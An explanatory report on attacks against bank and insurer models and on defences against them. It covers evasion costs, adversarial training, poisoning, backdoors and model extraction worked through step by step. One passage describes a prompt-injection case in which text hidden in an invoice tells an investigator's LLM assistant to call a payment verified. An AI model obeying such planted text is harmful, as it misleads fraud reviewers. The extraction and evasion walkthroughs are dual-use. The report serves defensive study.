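# Securing machine learning models in banking and insurance: threats, commercial products and evidence

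## Which models do banks and insurers run, and how can they be attacked?

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from past examples. The result is a model, which consists of a file of numbers and the code that applies them to new cases. Banks and insurers use models to flag fraudulent payments, estimate whether a borrower will repay, price policies, check identities and answer customers. Machine learning security means protecting these models from attackers, who may alter the inputs, corrupt the examples, copy the model or tamper with the software around it. Several companies sell products for this purpose. HiddenLayer, an American company, sells software that inspects model files for malicious code and monitors running models for signs of attack. Giskard, a French company, sells tools that test models, especially chatbots, for weaknesses.

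Most fraud and credit models use tabular data, which is arranged in rows and named columns, like a list of transactions. The most common technique for such data is gradient boosting, which accounted for 32% of all the uses that firms listed in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Transformers, the type of model used in chatbots, came second with 10%.

### The path of one card payment

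In an invented example, someone uses a customer's card to pay €480 at an online electronics shop at two in the morning. The bank that issued the card receives the shop's request and has a moment to approve or decline it.

The bank's software first turns the payment into features, which are the model's input columns. The amount, type of shop, country and hour come straight from the request. The software computes other features from the card's history, such as the ratio of this amount to the customer's average, the number of payments in the past hour, or whether the device has appeared before. Many institutions add fixed rules and graph analytics, which Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* describes as a map of relationships between people, accounts and behaviours. Only this map would show that five recently stolen cards share a delivery address.

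The model then produces a score. A gradient boosting model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the amount is more than five times the average or whether the device is new, and ends in a number. Training builds the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. For a payment *x*, the model adds up the numbers, F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x), and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 using p = 1/(1 + e^(−F(x))). A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5. The payment at the electronics shop has a sum of 1.6, which gives a score of 0.83. Because every question has a fixed cut-off, the score can stay the same while an amount falls by €50 and then drop sharply over the next euro.

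A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the bank has set it at 0.70, the software holds any payment that scores above 0.70 and raises an alert. If 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent, a threshold might catch 800 of them with a false-positive rate (the share of harmless payments wrongly flagged) of 0.5%. The bank would then also stop 4,995 honest payments, and only about one alert in seven would be real. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but inconvenience more customers, so where to set it is a business choice. Every bank therefore lets through payments within some range of scores, and a thief can avoid an alert by keeping a payment's score within that range.

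An investigator follows up the alert and perhaps phones the customer. Thirteen banks described this step to the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area. According to the ECB's summary, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), their fraud models run in real time and fraud experts follow up the alerts. All of the banks kept people involved at some stage, but in some cases only afterwards, for instance when a client complained. A payment that scores below the threshold may get no human attention.

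Finally, the customer denies making the purchase, the investigator labels it as fraud, and the bank adds the labeled transaction to the training data for its next model. If the payment had gone through, the bank would have received the label later, when the customer disputed the charge, or not at all.

Sources differ on how quickly such labels change the model. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, describes pipelines that retrain continuously with little human intervention. None of the 13 banks in *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) allowed a model to keep learning by itself after deployment. The banks were describing their own practices, and the paper warns against generalising from so small a sample. Still, this evidence comes from working banks, whereas Zeng and colleagues draw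 on the research literature. The difference matters to an attacker because, in a bank that retrains in steps, false labels have to get through a round of testing before they affect any payments.

### Other models in banks and insurers

Credit scoring models work much like the fraud model, with income, debts and repayment history as features and the chance of default as the score. Applicants supply some of that information. At the banks that spoke to the ECB, the models mostly supported human decisions, though some small retail loans were processed automatically. None of these banks used generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) for credit scoring.

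Anti-money-laundering systems look for patterns across many accounts and weeks, such as cash deposited in small sums and immediately sent abroad. An analyst reviews each alert and decides whether to report it to the authorities. Labels are poorer than in card fraud because no victim complains and the bank may never learn whether its suspicion was right.

Identity checks compare a photograph of a document with a selfie, a short video or a voice recording. The comparison is usually made by neural networks, which can process images and sound directly. Attackers can try to fool these checks with deepfakes, which are synthetic faces or voices that pass for a real person's. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), based on 42 interviews, lists voice, video and typing rhythm among the identifiers that AI can imitate.

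Insurers estimate what a customer's claims will cost and set a premium from the estimate. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed the industry and found that models also help sort claims and look for fraud, while newer systems extract data from invoices, audio recordings and medical reports.

Customer-service chatbots run on large language models, which take in text and generate text in reply. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can also do things like look up an account or start a refund. *AI Security in Financial Services* (Brauchler, 2026) describes an assistant that collects a customer's details, passes them to an underwriting model, fetches outside credit data and triggers the internal steps towards a loan. What a customer types to the assistant can therefore affect the inputs to the underwriting model, which is an older, tabular model.

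### How many firms use them

More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of the ECB's supervisory board. Far fewer reported using it for particular tasks. Of roughly 110 large banks, about 15 had AI credit scoring models in production and about 38 had AI fraud detection models. These counts are calculated from the speech's figures for banks that took part in a workshop. The ten workshop banks with AI credit scoring were about 67% of all the large banks that reported such models in production, and the ten with AI fraud detection were about 26%. Part of the gap between overall and specific use may come from how AI is defined, as Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether logistic regression, a much older scoring method, counts as AI under the EU's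 AI Act.

The newest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of 196 responding firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% two years earlier. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the respondents and the questions had changed, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, but most of the agents only make recommendations. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 2% of firms give agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used, or planned to use, agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

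The best recent count of AI use among insurers covers only generative AI. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 European insurers that responded to EIOPA's survey use it, mostly still as a proof of concept, and DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) adds that a further 23% plan to use it within three years. Of the uses they reported, 64% are internal and 36% are customer-facing. In Britain, 95% of insurers used AI of some kind in 2024, but that figure comes from only 19 firms.

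### Where an attack enters

Someone attacks a model when they choose their actions because of how the model will respond, or interfere with how the bank builds and runs it. A thief who buys a television with a stolen card and happens to get a low fraud score has committed fraud but has not attacked the model, because he would have done the same thing if the bank had no model. The distinction is unclear in practice. Federal Reserve Financial Services describes schemes that simulate normal transactions to evade risk scoring, and a criminal can do that from a general sense of what looks normal, without studying a particular bank. Deliberate evasion and ordinary fraud that happens to score low both leave a low score and a disputed charge in the records, which makes attacks hard to count.

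*Evasion* means changing an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. It occurs at the step where the software computes the features. The thief might split the €480 into smaller purchases, wait until the afternoon and choose a delivery address near the cardholder's home. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Zeng and colleagues include attacks on fraud detection that change only a few features. These suit a thief, who controls the amount and the hour but not the customer's spending history. The U.S. Treasury's definition of evasion as corrupting a model through a strategic input is slightly misleading, because evasion makes the model's answer wrong without changing the model.

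*Poisoning* means corrupting the data from which a model learns, including the labels. A gang could make hundreds of odd purchases on cards it controls and never dispute them, so that the bank labels the pattern as legitimate. A bribed investigator could enter false labels directly, with little effort. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A backdoored fraud model might work normally except that it approves any payment to a certain shop for an amount ending in 37 cents. The Treasury's definition of poisoning also includes direct changes to the numbers inside the model, which require access to the bank's systems.

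Two attacks use a model's answers to queries. *Model extraction* means building a working copy of the model from those answers. An attacker who submits enough payments and records what happens to each can train his own model on the results, then practise evasion on it without alerting the bank. *Membership inference* means working out from the answers whether a given person's record was in the training data. It relies on many models giving more confident answers on records they were trained on. In the payment example, a successful attacker might learn that a named person is a customer of the bank. Zeng and colleagues sort 17 types of attack by the stage at which they occur, but their scheme is a poor guide to membership inference because it concentrates on attacks that distort decisions and treats privacy only as a side condition.

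*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It cannot change the fraud score, because a gradient boosting model takes columns of values as input and does not follow instructions. But it could affect the investigators' review if the bank gives them a language-model assistant that summarises each case. An attacker could hide a line in an invoice or a delivery note instructing the assistant to describe the payment as already verified. Brauchler reports that testers commonly find instructions hidden in blank space, images or unusual characters, and that reviewers working at high volume are unlikely to notice subtle manipulation. He works for NCC Group, a consultancy that sells such tests, and he gives no counts.

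A *supply-chain attack* can enter at any step, because it arrives through a model file, dataset, software library or supplier that the firm relies on. Firms that build their own models are still exposed. Most banks in the ECB's workshops built their credit and fraud models in-house, but they often used open-source libraries or outside data and tended to run the models on a cloud provider's machines. Many of the institutions that the Treasury interviewed also mentioned suppliers that get their AI from other suppliers. In the 2026 British survey, third parties supplied 39% of AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated as most important, according to Lewis Silkin.

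### What attackers know and what they want

An attacker who has the whole model, including its trees, features and threshold, can compute any payment's score on his own computer and search for the easiest change that brings the score below 0.70. Researchers call this white-box access. In a bank, it is mostly limited to insiders and anyone who steals the model file.

An attacker who sees only a model's scores has to experiment, changing one feature at a time and keeping the changes that help. Card thieves rarely see a fraud score, but an insurer's quotation page shows a price to anyone who fills in the form, and that price may closely follow the pricing model's output. Lenders also reveal a little about their models when they explain a refusal. An applicant refused for "too many recent applications" learns that the model counts recent applications and that a higher number hurts.

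A card thief is usually in a worse position, because he learns only whether each payment went through, and a few declines may get the card blocked. He can instead train a substitute model on similar data, find changes to a payment that fool it, and hope that they also fool the bank's model. Zeng and colleagues list such transfer attacks among the threats to fraud detection. Whether these attacks succeed depends on how closely the substitute resembles the bank's model, which the thief cannot check without using up cards.

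Attackers differ in their aims as well as their knowledge. A thief wants money and needs only one fraudulent payment to go through, while an applicant who overstates his income to get a loan may not think of himself as an attacker. A competitor might want the pricing model, and a data thief might want the customer records behind it. The bank does not try to stop every fraud, because it weighs losses against the cost of investigators and of turning away honest customers. A saboteur could exploit that balance by pushing harmless payments above the alert threshold until investigators have more alerts than they can read.

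## Can fraudsters and borrowers alter their data to get past a model, and can training prevent it?

A thief with a stolen card wants to spend as much as the bank's model will let through. He can change some facts about a payment, but each change costs him something, so he looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold. Evasion is therefore an optimisation problem. If *x* is the payment he would like to make, *x′* the altered payment, p the model's score and τ the threshold, he tries to

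minimise cost(x, x′), subject to p(x′) < τ and x′ ∈ A(x).

A(x) is the set of payments that the fraudster could actually make in place of *x*. It excludes changes to features he does not control, such as the age of the customer's account, and impossible combinations, such as 12 payments in the past day but 15 in the past hour.

### What evasion costs in a toy model

The invented model below uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. The same formula that gradient boosting models use then converts this sum, called the logit, into a score between 0 and 1.

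logit = −3 + 0.004 × amount in euros + 1.5 if the device is new + 0.8 if abroad − 0.05 × account age in months

A thief tries to spend €900 from a new device abroad, on a card whose account is 10 months old. The logit is −3 + 3.6 + 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 2.4 and the score is 0.92. The bank holds any payment that scores 0.5 or more, which means a logit of 0 or more. If the thief uses a device the bank has seen before, the score falls to 0.71 and the bank still holds the payment. If he also cuts the amount to €600, the score falls to 0.43 and the payment goes through.

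He has given up €300 and also had to get hold of a known device, perhaps by infecting the customer's phone with malware. In fact he gave up more than he needed to, because with the known device any amount below €675 would have passed. An attacker who knows the weights can work out the best deal in advance:

| What the thief changes | Largest payment that passes | Spending given up |
|---|---|---|
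| Amount only | €299 | €601 |
| Amount, and he buys in the customer's country | €499 | €401 |
| Amount, and he uses a known device | €674 | €226 |
| All three | €874 | €26 |

Using a known device lets the fraudster take €375 more per payment at the same model score, which is the device's weight divided by the weight of one euro (1.5 / 0.004). If access to the customer's phone costs him more than €375, he is better off making a smaller payment, unless he can use the phone several times.

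A cheaper option for him is to make three payments of €299. All three would pass and bring him €897, because this model has no feature that counts recent payments. Real fraud models usually do, and in those models splitting a payment raises the score of each part.

### Why "small changes" are a poor measure for tables

Much of the research on evasion began with images. An image has thousands of pixel values, all on the same scale, and the attacker changes each by at most a small amount ε so that people don't notice. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It calculates whether slightly increasing each input would raise or lower the model's error L, then moves every input by ε in the direction that raises it, giving x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings any input that has moved by more than ε back within that limit.

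If the toy model's features were scaled to run from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε = 0.1 would produce a payment that no one could make, from a device that is 90% new, in a place that is 90% abroad, on an account that has suddenly aged. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) gives a real example from network connection records, where an attack without constraints put values as high as 247,739 into a column that should have held one of a few category codes. The same attack produced valid records when constraints were added.

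Columns also depend on each other. For example, a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332. If an attacker lowers the loan amount to $9,000 without changing the instalment, the lender's software can reject the application before the model scores it.

The other reason for keeping changes small is to hide them from people, but this hardly applies to payments. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that investigators see only the few payments that the system flags, so a thief who gets past the software does not need to look natural to a human. Cutting a payment from €900 to €300 is a large change mathematically, but nobody at the bank knows that the thief wanted to spend €900.

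### What happens when attacks obey the rules

Researchers at the University of Luxembourg began working on this problem with the bank BGL BNP Paribas. In *Search-based adversarial testing and improvement of constrained credit scoring systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tried existing attacks on a real credit scoring system. The group then built attacks that account for the constraints on valid data as they search. One of these, by Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), looks for records that fool the model, stay close to the original and satisfy every constraint. According to TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022), attacks that ignored the constraints failed, while this one succeeded in up to 100% of cases in some applications.

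In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rules matter by attacking the same neural network in several ways, with the same limit on the size of each change. The first attack ignored the rules, and the researchers discarded impossible records afterwards. The second repaired the record after every step, for instance by recalculating the instalment. The third also left unchanged any columns that an attacker could not control.

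On loans from Lending Club, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors, the first test produced an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the model's prediction. The second produced 2,071 and the third 2,832, or about a tenth of the test set. A lender that ran only the first test would have wrongly concluded that its model was almost immune to altered data.

The attack did better with fewer columns to change, apparently because blocking some columns kept it from breaking other rules and spoiling its own results. The published success rates imply that it changed about 2,830 predictions in both the second and third tests. These counts include every changed prediction, so some may be good loans that the attack turned into predicted defaults, which no borrower would want.

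On a dataset of online card payments, the order was different. The first test left no valid records, the second produced 93.7 and the third only 4.3. The model relied mostly on columns that customers cannot edit, so blocking changes to those columns stopped nearly all the attacks. Zeng, Bi and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the features attackers can change overlap with those the model relies on.

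### Attacks on card-fraud models

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested whether a thief could practise on one model and then fool another. They used a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained a logistic regression model, gave the attacker full knowledge of it and applied FGSM to the frauds it had caught. The share of frauds caught fell from 92% to 56%. They then gave 36 of the altered frauds that had fooled this model to a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, and 34 fooled it too.

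This result may not be strong support for transfer attacks, because the altered payments may not correspond to anything a thief could do. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers had replaced every column except time and amount with 28 mathematical mixtures of the original columns. The attack moved each column by 2.2. In one example, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, the time changed by about two seconds, and one of the mixtures fell from −0.15 to −2.35. A thief would need to find a purchase whose real details produced all 28 shifts at once, and the study does not show that one exists. Both models had also learned from the same dataset, whereas a thief would have to find his own records.

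Lunghi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows and controls much less. He chooses some features of a payment, such as the amount, and can see a few others, such as the type of card. The bank computes the rest from the histories of the customer and the shop's payment terminal, which he does not know. He also cannot practise, because every query is an attempted fraud. Their program uses reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. It proposes a payment, is told only whether it went through, and adjusts its next proposal to favour what has worked. It had to get past both a machine learning model and a simple rule that rejected any payment with a value among the most extreme 10%.

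On simulated card payments, the attacker's success depended heavily on the type of model. When he could not control the customer and terminal histories, 24% of his first 300 attempts and 28% of all 4,000 got past a random forest. Against a neural network with the same features, about 80% of the first 300 and 97% of all 4,000 succeeded. The two models were about equally good at catching ordinary fraud, so a bank that compared only their normal accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer the random forest.

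The forest did worse on the 2013 card payments. An attacker who controlled a quarter of the features succeeded in up to 69% of 4,000 attempts. This figure is harder to interpret than the one from the simulation because the columns were anonymous, so the researchers had to pick at random which ones he controlled.

These attacks are expensive because each refusal may use up a stolen card, and at a success rate of 24%, 228 of the first 300 attempts are refused. A gang that buys cards in bulk might accept that, but a thief with ten cards would run out before the program had learned anything. The bank might also notice the run of similar attempts.

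### Attacks on company accounts

Companies that borrow money or sell shares supply the figures that others use to judge them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and colleagues worked with accountants and a lawyer to find out whether a company could use an attack algorithm to falsify its accounts. They mainly attacked the M-score, which investors and regulators use to look for manipulated earnings. The M-score is a weighted sum of eight ratios, and a score above −1.78 suggests manipulation. The formula is public, so in this case it is realistic to assume that the attacker knows the whole model.

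The company wants to raise its earnings per share and lower its M-score, but these aims conflict. One of the score's eight ratios divides profit not backed by cash by total assets, and has a weight of 4.679. Inventing profit worth 5% of assets therefore adds about 0.23 to the score if nothing else changes. To offset this increase, the company has to alter other figures in its accounts.

The researchers kept the false accounts adding up by making most changes in pairs. For example, an invented sale raised both sales and the money that customers owe, and recording a maintenance bill as an equipment purchase lowered expenses and raised assets. The researchers capped the change to each basic item at between 5% and 40%.

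The researchers tested the attack on 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. A standard attack on earnings alone achieved both aims in 9% to 13% of the reports. Their own algorithm, which at each step focuses on whichever aim is furthest behind, achieved both in 49% to 66%.

The study counts any fall in the M-score as a success, even if the score stays above −1.78, so its result does not mean that half the companies would escape detection. When the researchers checked the same false accounts against a second published fraud score, which the algorithm had not tried to lower, that score improved in only 53% to 56% of cases. Raff and colleagues also note that the attack does not help a company get past auditors. These findings suggest that lenders should check business accounts with more than one formula, including at least one that borrowers cannot look up.

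### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists similar attacks later. In mathematical terms, ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average error as small as possible. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the calculation:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ ∈ A(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ]

Here *y* is the correct label and L is the model's error. The inner part finds the change to each record that most increases the current model's error, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those altered records. Training alternates between the two steps many times because each adjustment to the model changes which attack works best.

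Suppose thieves in the toy model can easily get hold of known devices. The inner step would give every fraudulent payment a known device. The device would then no longer separate frauds from honest payments, so the outer step would shift weight from it to features such as account age. The model would detect less fraud in ordinary use, because the device had been helping it catch thieves who did not fake one.

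Finding the worst possible change for every record would take too long, so the inner step uses an approximation such as FGSM or PGD. The model then learns to resist the changes that approximation produces, which may differ from the changes real attackers make.

The method also suits some models better than others. FGSM relies on how the error changes when an input changes slightly, but a decision tree's score changes only in jumps. Attacks on tree models have to search by trial and error, which takes longer. Research has therefore concentrated on neural networks. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) tested seven defences and more than 200 models, all of them deep neural networks, on data from finance, healthcare and security. Neither Zeng, Bi and colleagues nor the lending study described below applied adversarial training to gradient boosting, the most common technique in British financial firms.

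### What training achieved on loan applications

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested the method on 396,030 Lending Club loans. They trained logistic regression, simple neural network and transformer models to predict which borrowers would fail to repay. The attacks could alter only the applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balances, share of the credit limit in use, loan purpose and postcode.

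Besides FGSM and PGD, the researchers used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that reverses a decision, and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets some values to their maximum or minimum without using the model. They trained one version of each model on unaltered loans only. For the other versions, a fifth of the training examples came from one of the attacks or from a mixture of them. The table shows the share of defaults the transformer caught.

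| Training data | Unaltered loans | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| With FGSM | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| With DeepFool | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| With a mixture | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

Without adversarial training, the model caught 76% of defaults when the data was unaltered, 66% when it was altered with FGSM and 51% when it was altered with DeepFool. After training on FGSM, the model caught 94% of defaulters whose data had been altered with FGSM, but only 68% of those whose data was unaltered. The alterations made defaulters much easier for the trained model to catch, so the test cannot be a good imitation of a borrower who lies skilfully.

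The likely reason, which Niewzwaag and colleagues also give, is that FGSM moves the selected values by a fixed amount and the model learned to recognise that shift. The attack also appears to have altered only loans that ended in default, because the model correctly classified exactly the same share of good loans with and without it. The shift was therefore a reliable sign of default in the test data, but it would not be in practice, because borrowers can exaggerate by any amount and some who exaggerate do repay.

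The results for DeepFool are more believable. Training on DeepFool raised the share of defaults caught under that attack from 51% to 71%, slightly less than the same model caught on unaltered loans. This is the expected result if training removes most of the benefit of altering data but does not teach the model to treat the alterations themselves as a sign of default.

Training on one attack did not protect the model against every other kind of change. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the model trained on FGSM caught 66% of defaults, while the model with no adversarial training caught 74%. The model trained on a mixture of attacks did much better than the one trained on FGSM alone, but the mixture included every attack in the test, so the study does not show how that model would perform against a new one.

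Training on FGSM increased the transformer's overall accuracy on unaltered loans from 82.4% to 84.6% because the model approved more people, and most borrowers repay. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, it would have refused roughly 2,300 fewer good borrowers but missed about 920 more defaults. Missing a default usually costs a lender more than refusing a good borrower.

The lender may be able to reverse much of this drop in defaults caught by lowering the threshold, although it would then refuse more good borrowers again. In the study, the model still ranked borrowers almost as well as before. Its ROC AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, fell only from 0.905 to 0.901. With the mixture, the share of defaults caught on unaltered loans fell by only about one percentage point.

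The researchers repeated the experiment on a much smaller set of loans from Prosper, another American platform. Protection was again strongest when the training attack matched the test attack, and weak when the model was trained on FGSM and tested on salt-and-pepper noise, or the reverse. But the transformer gained much less than before and the simple neural network gained the most, so a lender could not have predicted from the first dataset which model to choose for the second.

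Zeng, Bi and colleagues also found that adversarial training was the best defence for a neural network against attacks that obeyed the rules. Their measure, PR-AUC, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for models that find rare bad cases without too many false alarms. On Lending Club loans, the attack reduced PR-AUC from 0.31 to 0.11, worse than random guessing on that dataset. Adversarial training restored it to 0.32. But here too, the researchers trained and tested the network with the same attack at the same strength.

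### Simpler defences

A bank can avoid much of the problem by relying on features that are hard to fake. In the toy model, no thief can make a 10-month-old account older. For the online payments in *FraudBench*, only about four changes succeeded when the attack could not alter columns outside the attacker's control. But the model must also give these features enough weight. The attacker got past the neural network that Lunghi and colleagues tested almost every time, even though the network had access to the same customer and terminal histories as the random forest.

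A thief who cannot change a feature such as account age can still choose a stolen card with an old account. If the account in the toy example were five years old, the original €900 payment from a new device abroad would score 0.48 and pass without any alteration. Someone with a hundred stolen cards could try the same purchase on all of them, and the cards with the oldest accounts would get through. Relying on account age would also make the bank hold honest new customers' payments more often.

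Ensembles combine several models in the hope that an input that fools one will not fool the rest. The evidence for them is mixed. In most of the tests by Lunghi and colleagues, a random forest, which is an ensemble of trees, resisted attack better than a neural network. Zeng, Bi and colleagues averaged the scores of logistic regression, gradient boosting and a neural network. The combination did well on the 2013 card payments but badly on the three datasets with realistic rules. This may be partly because models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, as the transfer results from Fok and colleagues suggest. Models that use different data, such as one for the payment and one for the device, might have fewer weaknesses in common, but none of these studies tested that.

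Business rules work best against things that should never happen. A rule can reject a loan whose instalment does not match its amount, or stop a card after five purchases in ten minutes. Rules that only look for unusual values are less useful, because an attacker trying to look like an ordinary customer does not need extreme values. Zeng, Bi and colleagues tried pulling extreme values back towards the average before scoring. This did not help on the Lending Club loans and made the results worse on two other datasets.

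Human reviewers do not see the payments that evade the model unless the bank sends them a random sample of approved payments. If the bank sampled one in every 1,000, a gang that used the same trick 300 times would have about a 26% chance of having at least one payment checked, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it as fraud. Customer complaints would probably reveal the pattern sooner.

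Review is more useful for loans, because there are fewer of them and the lender has time to ask for evidence. If the lender asks for payslips or bank statements, a borrower who lies about income has to forge them, which takes more effort and carries more legal risk. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with outside verification of the features that influence the model most. For a lender that does not yet verify income, verification is probably the better place to start, because it works however the borrower chose the false figure.

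### From public datasets to a live bank

The success rates in these studies do not estimate how often criminals could get fraud past a bank. Fok, Niewzwaag and their colleagues, and the main tests in *FraudBench*, gave the attacker access to a model's internal workings, which a card thief does not have. Lunghi and colleagues withheld that access but allowed up to 4,000 attempts against a model that never changed. They also gave the models equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments, although real fraud is rare.

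The Lending Club data leaves out applicants the lender refused, because only granted loans have a repayment record. Those applicants would have had the strongest reason to lie. The lending study also treats everyone who defaulted as a possible attacker, but some people default because they lose their jobs or fall ill.

Researchers disagree on what a borrower can change. Niewzwaag and colleagues let applicants alter their credit card balances and the share of their credit limit in use, which a lender can often check with a credit bureau. Zeng, Bi and colleagues rule out changes to credit bureau records. The size of the changes is also hard to interpret. In the lending study, FGSM could change each feature by up to a tenth of its range. If incomes ran from zero to $250,000, an applicant on the median income of $64,000 could claim $89,000. Some lenders would believe this and others would ask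 for proof.

Some of these limits lead the studies to understate the danger, because real criminals can do things that the attacks tested could not, such as spreading purchases over many accounts, bribing staff or spending months building up a normal payment history. Zeng and colleagues note in their survey that many defences have been tested only on simplified benchmarks and that results are hard to reproduce because banks' data is private. In one exception, Simonetto applied the Luxembourg group's defences to a real case from BGL BNP Paribas for a doctoral thesis, and reports that they made the system more robust. The bank was a partner in the research, so this is not an independent test.

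A bank could get a better answer by testing its own model. Its fraud team knows which features thieves have faked in past cases and roughly what a stolen card or a hijacked phone costs, so the bank could measure attacks in euros, as in the toy example, and see which would be profitable. It should also test attacks by someone who knows the model's weights, in case a thief manages to copy the model.

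## Can outsiders copy a model, expose its training data or corrupt what it learns?

A thief who knows a fraud model's weights can work out the most profitable payment before he tries it. If the model gives its exact score to anyone who submits a case, he may be able to calculate the weights from a handful of queries without breaking into the bank.

### Solving for a model's weights

A logistic regression model with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers: one weight per feature and a constant. An attacker can convert a score p back into the logit, so every query gives him one equation:

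ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The attacker can solve for d + 1 unknowns with d + 1 equations, as long as each query adds information the others don't. The toy fraud model in the previous section has four features, so he needs five queries. If he sent five payments that differed only in amount, he would learn nothing about how the device affects the score.

| Query | Score | Logit | What the attacker learns |
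|---|---|---|---|
| €100, known device, at home, new account | 0.0691 | −2.6 | Starting point |
| The same, but €200 | 0.0998 | −2.2 | 0.004 per euro |
| €100, but from a new device | 0.2497 | −1.1 | 1.5 for a new device |
| €100, but abroad | 0.1419 | −1.8 | 0.8 for a payment abroad |
| €100, but the account is 10 months old | 0.0431 | −3.1 | −0.05 per month |

The constant is −2.6 − 0.4 = −3, and the attacker now has the whole model. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with demonstrating this method.

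Rounding the scores makes the attack only slightly harder. With two decimals, the first two queries return 0.07 and 0.10, and the weight of one euro could lie between 0.0026 and 0.0052. If the attacker compares €100 with €1,000 instead, the range shrinks to between 0.0039 and 0.0041.

An attacker who sees only whether a payment goes through can find the amount at which the answer changes by halving the range with each attempt. Ten attempts are enough to find the cut-off to the nearest euro in a range of about €1,000. Four such searches, or about 40 queries, reveal every decision the toy model would make, though not its scores. A card thief would have to attempt 40 frauds to make those queries. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes the point that, for extraction in general, scores carry more information per query than yes-or-no answers, but an attacker with enough queries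 may not need them.

### Copying tree models

Tree models have no such short list of equations. A gradient boosting model with 1,000 trees, each six questions deep, can contain 64,000 end values and thousands of cut-offs. Raising the amount by €100 might change nothing or might affect several trees at once, and the attacker sees only the sum of the trees' outputs. He usually has to settle for an approximate copy, trained on the original model's answers. Researchers measure the copy's quality by its fidelity, the share of new cases where it agrees with the original.

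Magara and colleagues copied five types of model on six public datasets, using at most 1,000 queries each time. On crop records, their copies agreed with a random forest on 91% of new cases and with a single decision tree on 90%. On handwritten digits, the figures were only 73% and 50%. The tests favoured the attacker, who received full probabilities, knew the type of model and had some realistic records of his own. None of the datasets concerned loans or fraud, and the researchers did not test gradient boosting.

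The copy of the logistic regression model for digits reached 86%. The original had 16 features, so an attacker could in principle have calculated all its weights from 17 exact answers. When an attacker knows a model's formula, calculating the weights works better than training a copy to imitate its answers.

How much a lender reveals about its model by explaining its decisions depends on the kind of explanation. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, a single query is enough to copy a linear model's weights if the answer includes the gradient, which is how much the score responds to each feature. Researchers have also made exact copies of decision trees and random forests from counterfactuals, such as "you would have been approved with an income €3,000 higher". Magara and colleagues note that the attack on trees needs the nearest counterfactual within limits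 that the attacker chooses, which real services rarely provide.

They also tested simpler explanations that rank features by importance. On average, the rankings did not improve the copies. Adding typical cut-off values helped a great deal, but the attacker could usually calculate equally good ones from his own records. A lender would therefore probably gain little security by refusing to list the main reasons for a rejection.

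### What a copy is worth

A fraudster can practise on a copy only if its threshold is close to the original's. Overall fidelity doesn't reliably show this. In the first section's example, a copy that approved every payment would be useless to a fraudster, yet it would agree with the bank's model 99.4% of the time, because the bank stopped only 5,795 payments in a million.

A competitor could use a copy of an insurer's pricing model to find customers whom the insurer overcharges. If the insurer quotes €600 to a group of drivers who cost €450 to cover, the competitor can win them by offering €560. But the copy shows only what the insurer charges, so the competitor still needs its own claims data to know which quotes are too high. It also has to repeat the work whenever the insurer changes its prices.

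A bank can round the scores it gives to outsiders without making its own decisions less accurate, because it can still use the exact scores internally. However, outsiders such as brokers can no longer rank two applicants with the same rounded score. An insurer cannot round its quotes as much because customers need to know the exact price.

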